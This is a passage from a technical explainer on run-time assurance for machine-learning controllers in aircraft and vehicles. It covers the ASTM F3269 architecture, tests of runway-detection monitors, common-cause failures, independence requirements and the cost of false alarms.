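That leaves 6 − 3.7 − 0.5 = 1.8 metres, so the monitor must brake if the aircraft is further than that from the centreline on the side it is heading towards. For an offset *y*, position error *e*, speed *v*, delay *t*, braking rate *a*, heading *θ* and heading allowance *Δθ*, it brakes when

$$y + e + \left(vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}\right)\sin(\theta + \Delta\theta) > 6.$$

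At 5 metres per second the aircraft needs only 8.75 metres to stop, and the trigger moves out to 4.4 metres, which gives the network more room to correct itself. If a wet runway halves the braking rate, the aircraft needs 55 metres to stop from the original speed and drifts 6.7 metres sideways. Braking would then come too late even from the centreline, so the safety claim depends on the assumed braking rate as much as on the monitor's code.

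Some designs correct an unsafe command instead of switching controllers. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a formation-flying system in which a filter replaces an unsafe command with the closest one that respects the collision and boundary limits. A safety pilot can take over if the filter fails.

### What ASTM F3269 requires

The standards body ASTM turned this architecture into a standard, F3269. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is written mainly for unmanned aircraft but may also apply to parts of crewed ones. It calls the untrusted part the complex function and surrounds it with four trusted components:

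- The input manager checks data before the other components use them. For example, a compass reading stored as a 32-bit number could be in the billions, so the input manager rejects anything outside 0 to 360 degrees.
- The safety monitor compares the behaviour of the model or the aircraft with a trigger threshold.
- The switch passes on exactly one source of commands at a time.
- The recovery function is the fallback.

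The standard distinguishes the trigger threshold (1.8 metres in the example) from the predefined bounds (6 metres). Crossing the threshold starts a recovery, but crossing the bounds means the whole arrangement has failed. Designers must account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

They must also work out where the protection applies. If $D_M$ is the set of conditions in which some monitor can detect misbehaviour, and $D_R$ the set in which some recovery function can keep the aircraft safe, the protected region is

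$$D_{\mathrm{RTA}} = D_M \cap D_R.$$

The system may operate only inside this region. If GPS is the only monitor and it doesn't work beside a large hangar, the network is not allowed to steer there, even if the brakes work well.

F3269 sets no maximum rate for missed detections or false alarms. It recommends that designers specify an acceptable false-alarm rate and prevent rapid switching back and forth. It also warns against using run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed model.

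With a conventional monitor and fallback around the model, manufacturers may be able to upgrade it after certification with fewer changes to the approval, because retraining the network would leave the evidence for the monitor and fallback largely intact. They would still have to check how often the new network triggers the fallback and whether it makes errors that the monitor can't detect.

### What a monitor can check

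The runway monitor is simple because GPS measures the quantity that matters. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) explains why vision networks are harder to monitor. Often no conventional method can do the network's job, and a rule about the values of its nodes means little to a safety engineer. Many monitors therefore check for signs that the network may be wrong, without a correct answer to compare against.

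Dario and colleagues tested three such monitors on a small network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing:

- The operating-domain monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the limits of a normal approach.
- The unfamiliar-input monitor measures each picture's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges. It rejects a picture if any of these is extreme compared with the training pictures.
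- The internal monitor records values from one of the network's last layers for correct detections in training, groups them, and draws a box around each group. It rejects a detection whose values fall outside every box.

The test used 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 runways that were not in the network's training data. The network's box counted as wrong unless it closely matched the true one. The first three result columns are shares of all pictures. The last, calculated from them, is the error rate among the pictures that the monitor accepted.

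| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Error rate after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected 39% of the correct answers. Answers for the pictures that passed were therefore only slightly more reliable than answers for the original set. On this set, the unfamiliar-input monitor did little better than rejecting the same number of pictures at random.

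The false-alarm figure for the operating-domain monitor is somewhat harsh, because it includes correct answers from positions where the network was not meant to work. The monitors and the network were also basic, chosen to illustrate the categories. Dario and colleagues still conclude that such monitors reduce availability too much for safety-critical use.

The unfamiliar-input monitor did better on deliberately degraded pictures, but not consistently. With the strongest added noise, it caught every error, but only because it rejected every picture. With a medium frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of the pictures, and the monitor caught fewer than one in six of those errors.

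Developers can also estimate uncertainty by training several networks for the same task and treating disagreement between them as a warning. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) found that this did not accurately predict when a taxiing aircraft would leave the runway. Networks trained on similar data can agree on a wrong answer, and many errors do no harm. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) note that a vision error that doesn't matter for a stationary robot could be catastrophic for a fast drone. They instead train a detector on images that lead a simulated aircraft off the runway. This method targets the right failures, but the detector is itself a trained model and needs its own safety evidence.

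A monitor can check something easier than perception, which is the best reply to the objection that perception errors have no simple check. It doesn't have to recognise a pedestrian if a radar can show that something solid is in the truck's path, or find the centreline in an image if GPS shows that the aircraft is about to leave the runway. This works much better for checking collisions and positions than for identifying objects or interpreting signs, because a radar may not distinguish a person from a harmless object and no second sensor can confirm what a road sign means.

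### Errors that also defeat the monitor

Suppose a network makes 0.001 dangerous errors per hour and its monitor misses 1 in 10,000 of them. If the misses are independent of the errors, the combined rate is

$$0.001 \times 0.0001 = 0.0000001 \text{ per hour}.$$

Now suppose that 1% of the network's errors have a cause that also defeats the monitor, such as a power dip or an error in the runway map. The rate becomes

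$$0.001 \times (0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.0001) \approx 0.00001 \text{ per hour},$$

which is a hundred times worse. Improving the monitor barely helps, because even one that catches all the other errors leaves the rate at 0.00001. Neither figure meets the usual target of one in a billion hours for a catastrophic failure.

Shared causes must account for at most 1 in 10,000 of the network's errors if they are to add no more failures than independent misses do. By the 3/*p* rule, showing this by testing takes about 30,000 dangerous errors, and the monitor must catch every one. At 0.001 errors per hour, collecting that many would take 30 million hours of operation. Testers can inject errors instead, but the result then depends on whether the injected errors have the same causes as real ones. Most of the case for independence therefore has to come from the design.

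### Lower levels for the model and independence for the monitor

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped revise the standard, explain in *ASTM F3269* that the assurance level moves from the model to the components around it. If the function is safety-critical enough to need level A, the monitor, switch and fallback all need level A, but the model may have no conventional assurance.

ARP4754A, the general standard for aviation system development, is stricter. If independent parts must all fail to cause a catastrophe, it allows one part at level A with the others no lower than C, or two parts at level B. A network behind a level A monitor would therefore still need at least level C. EASA rules out even that reduction for early machine learning projects, and the FAA gave Collins no reduction. Developers can propose F3269's architecture to an authority, but following it doesn't guarantee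 a lower level.

In cars, ASIL decomposition can reduce the network's level if the other element can meet the safety requirement by itself. For medical software, IEC 62304 lets manufacturers consider risk controls outside the software when they choose its class. Under MIL-STD-882E, an independent safeguard might not lower the index, as with the driverless truck's radar.

Wherever a standard allows a reduction, the developer has to show that the model can't disable its own protection. In practice, this means separating at least four things:

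- **Memory.** The operating system or hardware must prevent a faulty inference engine from overwriting the monitor's data. Otherwise, one bad array index could change the 6-metre limit.
- **Processor time.** The monitor needs a guaranteed time slot or its own processor, so that it still runs if the network gets stuck. It should also treat a late answer from the network as a failure. In NASA's drone flight tests, described by Ancel (2024), the run-time assurance ran independently of the untrusted autopilot.
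- **Sensors.** If the network and the monitor use the same camera, a dirty lens can mislead both.
- **Libraries.** If both use the same matrix library, one rounding bug can affect both. Giving each its own copy protects the monitor's memory, but both copies still contain the bug. A monitor that only adds and compares a few numbers can do without the library.

Separate processors don't help if both programs contain the same wrong assumption. If the designers of the network and the monitor both used a map that puts the runway 5 metres too far left, the GPS check would confirm the wrong path.

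### Taxiing and collision-avoidance tests

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a Collins Aerospace demonstration in which a neural network steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. Three conventional monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline, one using GPS, one using edges and patterns in images, and one using measured accelerations. The system selects the estimate it rates most reliable and predicts where the aircraft would stop, then commands normal speed, a slower speed or a halt. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data, which helps determine when to resume normal speed.

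The team deliberately used badly trained networks, such as one trained only on morning images and tested at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The slides don't give the number of runs or false alarms, so the demonstration shows that the design can work but not how reliably it does.

Its monitors are also less independent than they appear. The image-based estimate can reset the GPS position, and either one can set the starting point for the acceleration-based estimate. A misleading mark on the ground could fool both the network and the image-based monitor, and the error could then spread to the other two monitors. Cofer also raises the more basic question of whether engineers can always build a monitor and fallback that are easier to verify than the model.

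In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) trained a network for a similar task on 40,000 images from clear mornings and tested it in a flight simulator that added rain, snow and darkness. In one set of 20 runs without protection, the aircraft left the runway every time after rain began.

Their monitor is a second network that compresses and then reconstructs each image. It reconstructs unfamiliar images poorly, so a large reconstruction error triggers the brakes. The team set the braking threshold using 100 simulated runs and evaluated it on 900 more. With the permitted risk set at 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the stops prevented an aircraft from leaving it. The monitor almost never braked when the first network's estimates had stayed within their error limits, even with the permitted risk reduced to 5%.

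These results are much better than those for the landing pictures, partly because the weather changes were drastic and the fallback only had to stop a slow aircraft. The statistical guarantee holds only if the weather in service has the same distribution as in the 100 runs. Guaranteeing a lower miss rate also requires more data. For a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, the team would need about 10,000 recorded runs in which the network failed. With fewer, the monitor could meet the guarantee only by braking all the time.

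*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to avoid collisions without a verified fallback controller. Software checks during flight whether the controllers' proposed commands are safe, so even the fallback can be a neural network. In a case study with groups of simulated F-16s, the method provably prevented collisions although the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. The safety claim then depends on the checking code and its model of how the aircraft fly.

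### A fallback can create its own danger

Braking to a stop is a poor fallback if another aircraft is about to land on the same runway. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that lands when its vision fails, which is dangerous over a busy road. Verifying the landing code wouldn't help, because the code could work correctly and still land the drone in traffic.

The proposed remedy is to plan the fallback before the vision fails. At every step, the software calculates a normal route and an emergency route that doesn't depend on vision. It makes a normal move only if the drone could still reach a safe landing area afterwards. In the simulation, the drone slowed down before the road and crossed once it could reach the far side safely. When a version of the software planned the emergency landing only after the vision failed, the drone came down in the road.

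This answers the objection when engineers can identify a safe place in advance and the aircraft can reach it without the failed sensor. The approach is harder to apply to a car in fast traffic, where stopping, continuing and changing lanes can all be dangerous. It also restricts normal operation, because the drone has to wait at some roads it could probably have crossed.

Handing control back to the network also needs care. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) says that in the traditional simplex design, the fallback stays in control permanently once it takes over. The paper presents a version that can return control to the network and also retrains it, and one of the test cases is an artificial pancreas. A manufacturer with a frozen model could return control to the network without retraining it.

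### What false alarms cost

A monitor that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in 10,000 is a false alarm, it raises 3.6 false alarms an hour, which would make a taxiing aircraft useless and possibly dangerous to others. The operators might then switch the monitor off.

Designers can require several alarms in a row before the fallback takes over. Requiring three would reduce false alarms to one in a trillion sets of three checks if they were independent, but they tend to come in runs, like missed signs in successive video frames. The two extra checks also add 0.2 seconds, during which the aircraft travels another 2 metres, so the trigger has to move about 0.25 metres closer to the centreline. This causes more interventions.

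A milder first response is often better. Cofer's system slows the aircraft before resorting to a stop, which shortens the stopping distance and gives both the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. A false alarm then causes a delay of a few seconds instead of a blocked runway. A less obvious problem with safety filters in cars is that a car could pass every check and still end up stranded. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that these filters mainly check for immediate dangers such as collisions, not whether the vehicle can still complete its journey.
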